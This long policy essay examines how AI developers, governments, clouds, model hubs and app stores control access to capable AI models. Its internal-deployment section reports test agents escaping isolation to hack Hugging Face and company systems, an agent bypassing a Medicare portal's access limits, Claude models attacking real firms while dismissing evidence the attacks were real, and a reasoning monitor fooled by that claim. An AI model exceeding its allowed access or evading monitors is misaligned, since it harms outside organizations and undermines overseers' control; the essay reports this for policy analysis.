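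The test involved no applicants, so it can't show whether Anthropic approves the right people. To find out, Anthropic could pay testers to apply with false documents or take over approved accounts, as it already pays people to attack its classifiers. This matters most for Red Team Access, because if that tier's filters rarely stop an attack, safety depends on vetting, monitoring and account security. The test also can't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, because every task was a multistage operation of the kind that tier is supposed to restrict.

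### The executive order and the June shutdown

Until June 2026, companies made these decisions themselves. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This review comes before even selected customers get the model, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release.

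Participation in the review is voluntary, and one clause of the order rules out mandatory licensing or advance clearance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that this period was reportedly 90 days.

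Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export."

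Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed nationality checks. With such checks, a similar order would affect fewer people, but every user would have to show an AI company proof of citizenship.

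The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. It argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow gap, saying that the same standard, applied generally, would stop nearly all new releases.

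Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied much of it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the directive, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). DW reported that the administration had cited the danger of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere misusing powerful models. That concern is serious, but it does not explain why a model should be withdrawn over an exploit that weaker models could also write.

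Part of the trouble was that companies and officials had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because existing models could already do the same thing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard, which could make the next dispute easier to settle. But the firms drafting it also sell AI models, so they have an interest in making recalls hard to justify.

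Access returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," as Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, but only to a small group of organizations that the government had approved.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It flags more harmless coding requests than before, so the settlement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concern about foreign users.

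The government also intervened in an OpenAI release. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default." The restriction lasted about two weeks.

### The unpublished framework and the "trusted partners"

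Executive Order 14409 left officials to settle its most important terms by August 1. They had to design the voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. They also had to use a classified test of hacking ability to define a "covered frontier model," the kind of model the government would ask to review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy would let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

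Meanwhile, the government's role in choosing customers appeared to grow. On July 17 CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that a new program named Gold Eagle would give the government authority over which partners received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Accounts of the report differ on whether the government already had this control. Quartz (2026) described the administration as moving to take control, while Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the companies' partner lists already required government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary.

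Officials went through the framework with selected companies on August 4, and the White House said it would not publish the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents. During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

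The day after the meeting, De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, said roughly 100 organizations had been approved and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Businesses still wanted to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

The government still had a role after Anthropic reorganized its program in October. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials, and says it is working with them to make more organizations eligible in the US and abroad. It mentions no such review for the two lower tiers in its published rules.

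### Should the government choose?

There is a good case for government review before release. The Congressional Research Service compares advanced AI models to sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, which governments have reviewed for decades. It suggests that early testing could reveal dangers while few people have access to a model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also accepts the case for review, but objects to nearly everything about how the administration has gone about it.

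A single government list of approved customers could also cover both Anthropic and OpenAI. Without one, neither company can stop a customer it rejects from applying to the other. The reseller in the chikungunya case similarly sent refused prompts to a competitor's model. Before June, two private companies were deciding which banks and security firms got the best defensive tools first, which was not a neutral process either, and officials at least answer to an elected government.

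Speed is a weaker argument. The government can act within hours, as it did on June 12, but it took 18 days to lift the restrictions, and the public evidence suggests they were a mistake. Central control also makes each mistake more harmful. As De Mooy points out, universities, hospitals and banks that had built on Anthropic's models learned that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning.

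The objection to secrecy is the easiest to meet. The government has a good reason to classify the test, because a published test would show hostile states which abilities it fears most and how it measures them. It has much less reason to hide which kinds of ability trigger a review. De Mooy notes that US export rules specified publicly the strength of encryption that made a product subject to control, while the methods for assessing products stayed secret. The government could do the same for AI and also publish how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and what the results are.

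Because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't check whether the administration has used the list to reward friends. No public evidence shows that it has. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Some of Trump's allies had publicly blamed Anthropic's chief executive for stirring up alarm about Mythos, which made neutral rules more important.

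Small firms and foreigners are at a particular disadvantage. De Mooy argues that researchers and smaller firms will never have the standing to negotiate a place on an informal list. Under its October program, Anthropic publishes what evidence a small firm needs and lets individuals apply, which shows that a better process is possible. Foreign defenders were left out when Mythos 5 first returned in June, because Anthropic could restore it only to a set of US organizations. Companies around the world run the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that a bank abroad cannot find may also endanger American users.

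The lack of appeal may be the most serious defect, because it makes the others harder to correct. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons and a right to appeal to a different government authority. The review would also have a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. Customers left off the list need similar protections, at least a published standard and a way to ask for reconsideration.

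Developers are less free to refuse the review than the word "voluntary" suggests. An executive order alone can't create a new licensing system, so a company may lawfully decline the review. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not specify how the government might then obtain the model. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a weakness, since the most dangerous model could come from a developer that declines. But every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June, and De Mooy suspects that they comply because resisting would hurt them more than complying.

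Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a statute would give officials more formal power than the order does, but it would also set rules that developers and customers could hold officials to.

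## What a developer's API cannot reach

Account checks, filters and lists of approved customers apply when a customer's request reaches the provider's computers. They don't stop a person who runs a downloaded model, and they are much less effective than intended against someone who copies a hosted model or uses another person's account. They also don't bind the developer's own staff, who can turn the filters off. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing with the filters off broke into other organizations' systems.

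### Downloaded models

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or cut off the people who download it, and those people can train away its refusals. Some open models have few refusals to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

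How much this matters depends on how far open models trail hosted ones. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He takes an open model's score on an index of general ability, finds when a publicly available hosted model first scored as high, and counts the days since then. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out, according to a summary on the Japanese news site HeadTopics. By December 3, 2026, it was 93 days behind, because the count keeps running until a better open model appears.

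The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Much of the difference probably comes from the skill measured. When Epoch AI compared general ability in May, it found an average lag of four months, close to Raschka's figure. Timing also plays a part, because Epoch AI published its hacking estimate on October 16 and Raschka's day counts imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later, in early November.

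The measured lag can also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by training on leaked questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that an earlier Moonshot model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice. Raschka also compares open models only with publicly available hosted models. The lag behind models that developers keep for themselves or for approved customers is longer.

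Over a longer period, the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

### What a few months are worth

Even if a provider could block a dangerous capability perfectly, the people it turned away could wait for an open model that has it. The block would delay them by roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. If that lag is six to seven months, a downloadable model with similar hacking skills would be due in October or November.

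At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Working backward from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so the result doesn't mean that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview. But by then anyone with enough computing power could use an open model to write the kind of attack that Anthropic's filters block for unverified users.

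Many attackers don't have that computing power. The browser maker Mozilla estimated a general lag of about 4.4 months in September, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that this applies to open models running in data centers. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup has at least 64 specialized chips. The best open models that fit on a single server are considerably weaker. A small criminal group would have to use a weaker model or rent computers from a company that might ask questions, while a government could run the full model in private.

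The lag could also grow if fewer developers publish the weights of their best models. Meta used to release its leading models openly but kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Developers are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, as summarized by the Japanese trade site @IT.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concluded in June that it was too late to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. Uren was commenting on a warning in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organizations to prepare. But preparation takes time, and a delay is valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, for example, found many thousands of software flaws while few outsiders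 had a comparable model. The benefit depends on how many fixes have reached users, and the Firefox result suggests that a slow update can now be dangerous in itself.

A few months of extra time probably help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. However, making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as information. Critics of restrictions on open models cite these practical barriers, which could give society more time than comparing models alone would suggest.

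Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face, a widely used model hub, was attacked in July 2026, its staff asked hosted models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. @IT reports that the staff then switched to a GLM model, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) adds that they ran it on their own computers. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its Trusted Access program, and earlier approval might have avoided the problem. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and it may not want to send evidence of a break-in to another firm.

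Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Within days 235 companies had signed, including Microsoft, IBM and, a day late, Google and OpenAI. Many of them profit from open models, as Nvidia does by selling the chips that run them. Their argument is convincing for a model that adds little to what attackers can already get, since defenders gain a tool that nobody can take away from them. It is much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new skill, because releasing that model ends any delay the hosted providers had achieved.

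### Copied models and borrowed accounts

A company can also reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation. It sends the hosted model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The company never obtains the original weights, but it decides what its own model will refuse.

The provider's filters keep the most dangerous answers out of the copied material, but they are only a partial defense. A company distilling a model mostly wants good examples of ordinary work such as coding and reasoning, and no single request for these looks suspicious. The provider has to look for unusual volumes and patterns instead, which is harder if the requests come from many accounts.

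Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and at banning US companies from using Chinese models. @IT reports that AI developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear how copyright law applies to models. A contract may be of little use against a foreign company that got its access through someone else.

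Distillation does not seem to be the main reason that open models are so close behind. Mowshowitz thinks copying from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but leaves much of it unexplained. Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, also doubted that distillation alone could explain the results, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. If they are right, a provider that stopped all distillation would gain some time, but Chinese developers would still publish strong models.

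Resold and stolen accounts leave the provider with more control, because the requests still pass through its filters and it can still cut the accounts off. But the provider can no longer judge the customer, so bans on particular people or countries stop working, as with the reseller that gave researchers in an unsupported country access to Claude. The danger is greatest when an account has access to restricted models or its requests are refused less often. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating reports that unauthorized users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's portal on the day the company announced the model.

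### Models under test inside the companies

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. Developers use unreleased models to do research and write code, and they also test the models' abilities. When they test hacking skills, they usually turn off the filters that apply to customers, because blocked requests would hide the model's full ability. Safety then depends on the test environment and whoever is monitoring it.

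The best-documented failure involved agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on OpenAI's research computers, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They escaped, searched for the test answers and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

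OpenAI's customer controls were irrelevant because there was no outside customer to verify or ban. The filters were off on purpose, and the company had never intended to release the research model, as OpenAI (2026) explained. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered this one.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The break-in took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged its agents on July 19, and on July 20 its staff realized that the agents might be behind the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made this public a day later.

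OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff investigated suspicious activity from an ExploitGym test on June 27 and decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5 they found that someone had taken over an internal software service, and they shut it down. Hacking tests resumed two days later. The company now says some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

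OpenAI later found that the system it uses to review agents' actions for customers would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. In a separate test, putting the models in the usual ChatGPT setup made them less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure, by a factor of up to 100 or more. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained after it knew what to look for. Still, they suggest that the company already had useful controls and was not using them where its most capable model was running. A test of hacking ability requires a model that doesn't refuse, but the tester can still keep some checks on what the model does to other people's computers.

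#### The Medicare portal

An earlier breach took much longer to come to light. During another internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), the agent bypassed the access limits on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It retrieved non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregate figures, not patients' medical histories.

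This agent ran inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament. As with Hugging Face, no outside customer was involved, so identity checks and account bans could not have helped. But the agent's task was to find information online, so OpenAI could not have cut off its internet access and instead needed to limit what it could do online.

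OpenAI found the breach by August 11 or 12, in a review of billions of past test and training runs. On September 1 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. The company first notified the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the email until nine days after it was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23, and a government task force is examining whether anyone broke the law.

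OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, given how many records it was reviewing. But OpenAI told Hugging Face of its suspicions on the day it found the evidence, so it could have given Australia a preliminary warning too. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and without OpenAI's email the government might never have found out.

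#### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents. All four happened in hacking tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and the connection was open. The table combines Anthropic's two accounts, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

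| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and copied some of its data | July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | July 24 |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's application, and stopped after recognizing that it was real | July 24 |
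| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | August |

Anthropic contacted the organizations affected by the first three incidents on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

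Anthropic was in effect the customer at risk of breaking the rules, so its usage policy and identity checks had no role. It had also left its hacking filters off for the tests. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents, the ones it has studied in depth.

At first the company described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' behavior was also at fault. Mythos 5 in particular had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and in most reruns it continued the attack even when researchers made that evidence clearer. The evaluation group METR is now investigating all four incidents.

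Internal monitoring could close part of this gap. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block such behavior. Another new monitor checks a model's written reasoning afterward for signs of sabotage and recklessness, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

Developers also share unfiltered models with outside testers. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

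### Which risks an API can reduce

An API gives a provider useful control over some risks:

- **Beginners seeking dangerous help from a hosted model.** Filters can block most of their requests, and the provider can close the accounts of those who keep trying.
- **Skilled or disguised misuse of a hosted model.** Monitoring and identity checks make this harder, but some offenders will get through or move to another company.
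- **Misuse of approved, resold or stolen accounts.** The provider can limit what each account does and cut it off, once it notices.
- **Distillation.** Quotas and monitoring can slow the collection of answers, but the provider can't recall a model that someone has already trained on them.

It leaves others untouched:

- **Misuse of open-weight models.** A hosted provider's filters have no effect on someone who already has a capable enough model.
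- **Harm from a developer's own tests and internal use.** The developer can run similar checks on itself, but no customer-facing rule makes it do so.
- **Late or missing disclosure.** Controls on customers don't oblige a developer to look for incidents involving its own models, or to tell the victims promptly.

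## Proposals to make clouds, model hubs and app stores enforce safety rules

A developer's rules cover only the people who use its models through its own service or a partner's. Cloud providers, model hubs and app stores deal with many developers, so if a few of them enforced a rule, it would also cover products whose makers have weak rules or none. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments already rely on private companies to enforce rules. For example, airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks must keep records and block illicit payments.

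Four proposals would apply the same idea to AI. The table shows what each involves and how far it had got by December 2026.

| Who enforces | What they check | What happens on failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Who their largest customers are and how much computing they use | Report to the government, loss of access | On paper: a US rule proposed in 2024 but not adopted |
| Model hubs | Uploaded models, their descriptions and licenses, and reports of misuse | Restricted access or removal | Practice, mostly under the hubs' own rules |
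| App stores and payment firms | What an app does and how it prevents abuse | Rejected updates, removal, loss of payments | Practice, mostly under the companies' own rules |
| Websites that AI agents visit | Which agent is visiting and who answers for it | Refusal or limited access | Mostly on paper |

### Cloud providers and large training runs

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent from cloud providers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do.

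The checks would apply to customers above a threshold of total computation. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can already estimate this figure:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

A customer renting 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would reach a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ operations after about 58 days. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would come after about 29 and 46 days. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. They proposed setting the initial threshold at roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. At the time, that would have covered only a handful of models.

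To pass, a company would name its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, and explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The provider would check these details against government registries and lists of sanctioned organizations. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern. The government could then order the provider to suspend a customer, whereas it can't recall chips once it has allowed a company to export them.

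Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers more to do, including refusing to run models that lack a required license. They found that a provider can probably distinguish training from everyday use of a model, and measure how much computing each takes, without looking at the customer's code or data. But without that access, it can't tell what data the developer trained the model on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider would therefore know that a customer was training a very large model, but not whether the model was dangerous.

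Customers could also try to stay under the threshold. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their money into smaller transactions to avoid the reports. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Splitting also has a technical drawback, since developers prefer to train on one large group of closely connected chips. Shell companies, which hide the real buyer, may be harder to detect.

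The banking precedent also shows that reporting duties do little without penalties. Compliance with the US bank reporting law was low for more than a decade while regulators did not enforce it. Reporting rose sharply after they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

A high threshold spares small customers paperwork, but it misses dangerous uses that need little computing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialized models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, even though they don't require large training runs. The scheme would also do nothing about a criminal who rents servers to run an open-weight model. The recommended setup for Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has at least 64 chips, and at the speed in the example above, 64 chips would take about 25 years to reach the threshold.

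#### The US rule that never took effect

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that shared some of these aims. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, and would let the department bar particular foreigners or customers in particular countries. Providers would also have to report foreigners who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

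Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal would require identity checks on small foreign customers as well as large ones, which could catch the criminal with 64 chips. However, it would exempt Americans, whom their scheme would cover. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule mainly as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American computers.

Providers would have to report a training run if they had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness that a run was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be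 able to rely on customers' own statements about their models. This would spare providers from investigating their customers, but the customers with the most to hide would be the least likely to answer honestly.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, from the last days of Trump's first term, called for identity checks on cloud customers, so the department may still be able to require those checks. For now, US cloud providers decide how closely to examine most customers.

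### Model hubs and the models people upload

Cloud KYC covers the development of large models, while model hubs become involved later, when someone shares a model with the public. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for extremism. He let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face had to improvise because it had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it on the site. Staff eventually blocked access completely.

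Hugging Face has since written rules that consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Gorwa and Veale explain that a hub can judge a model by its intended use, its known misuse or what it could do. The intended use is easiest to check because the uploader usually describes it, but the uploader can lie. Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, said that human moderators would review new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a child. Civitai seemed to rely on uploaders to mark their own models, which someone planning abuse is unlikely to do.

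Judging a model by its abilities would be more useful for safety, but it takes expertise and testing. Many abilities also have both good and bad uses. For example, GitHub, a site for sharing software, hosts a toolkit of known ways to break into computers because security staff use it to test their own systems. A model hub faces the same problem when it decides whether to host a model that is good at hacking.

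When a model fails to meet safety rules, the hub can restrict access instead of deleting it. It can require users to log in, accept a license and give their contact details, or it can turn off features that let people run the model with a click. These steps deter casual users. Removing a model has a limited effect, because people who already have the file can upload it again. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women from ordinary photos, yet several versions were on the site in late 2023. When Civitai tightened its rules, one user reported spending an hour downloading models of celebrities in case they disappeared.

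European law gives hubs few specific duties, so they have considerable freedom to do very little. Gorwa and Veale found that the main provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while GitHub reported 11 to 12 million. The EU's AI Act was not written for hubs either, although regulators can use general product safety powers to order a model's removal.

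### App stores, payment firms and the Grok case

App stores have more leverage than hubs over companies that sell to the public. The clearest test came in January 2026 and involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. In late December, Grok had begun complying with large numbers of requests to undress people in photos. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes the results as far more explicit than the average accessible AI model would produce.

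The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of Grok's images and found 101 sexualized images of children. From this sample it estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images in 11 days, according to The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*. Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could have blocked these requests from the start. Intermediaries are most useful in cases like this, where the developer could prevent harm but doesn't.

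By January 9, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers, a step critics called "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, 2026). The same day, three Democratic senators published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until X fixed the problem (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026). Both stores' rules already prohibited such material. The senators also pointed out that the companies had quickly removed other apps after the Trump administration called them a risk to immigration officers (iDrop News, *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?*).

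Apple said nothing in public, but it described its actions in a letter to the senators, quoted in The Indian Express' *Apple threatened to kick Musk’s Grok AI chatbot off App Store*. Apple wrote that it had found that X and Grok broke its rules and had told their developers to plan better moderation. It rejected a first update as inadequate. It then decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. It approved Grok after more changes.

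Apple's threat probably helped, although xAI was also under pressure from California's attorney general and facing a possible ban in Britain. Grok was making fewer such images, but carefully worded prompts could still produce them, according to *Apple Quietly Threatened to Pull Musk's Grok From App Store*, Particle.news' summary of reporting by NBC News. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports that both stores still carried Grok in December 2026.

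#### Apps that hide what they do

Smaller "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, have been harder for the stores to control than Grok, which was easy to find. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 100 of them in Apple's and Google's stores. Apple then removed 28 and Google 31, according to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull ‘nudify’ apps after probe finds platforms profited*. Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple removed several more in July, after legal action over the apps.

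In October Apple made its rules more explicit. Apps that host users' content must now filter out intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones, and let people report abuse. Apple can also expel developers who hide an app's real purpose during review (Engadget's *Apple updates App Store rules*). But the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published that month, found 135 nudify apps available to test accounts for a 13-year-old. Apps the stores had removed still worked on the test phones.

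Two weeks later, AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reported that Apple had removed 19 apps that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features. Review before release offers little protection against this trick, because a developer can switch on a feature after approval. The stores could retest apps after release, using ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't recognize. So far, the stores have mostly removed apps that outsiders found.

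Some lawmakers want to impose firmer duties. Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out* reports that the European Parliament approved a ban on nudify apps in March 2026, with exceptions such as consent. Britain's government proposed requiring tech companies to act within 48 hours on intimate images shared without consent. Sherman, who works for the feminist campaign group UltraViolet Action, wants US state attorneys general to sue the app stores. Virginia and Oregon had recently sued Musk's company SpaceX over Grok's images, but not Apple or Google.

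#### Cutting off the money

Payment firms can put pressure on a product even if it isn't in an app store. In 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the pornography site Pornhub over allegations about its content. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) calls this the first time major payment networks exercised something like editorial judgment over a legal business. In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 US states and territories asked technology and financial companies to act against sexual deepfakes.

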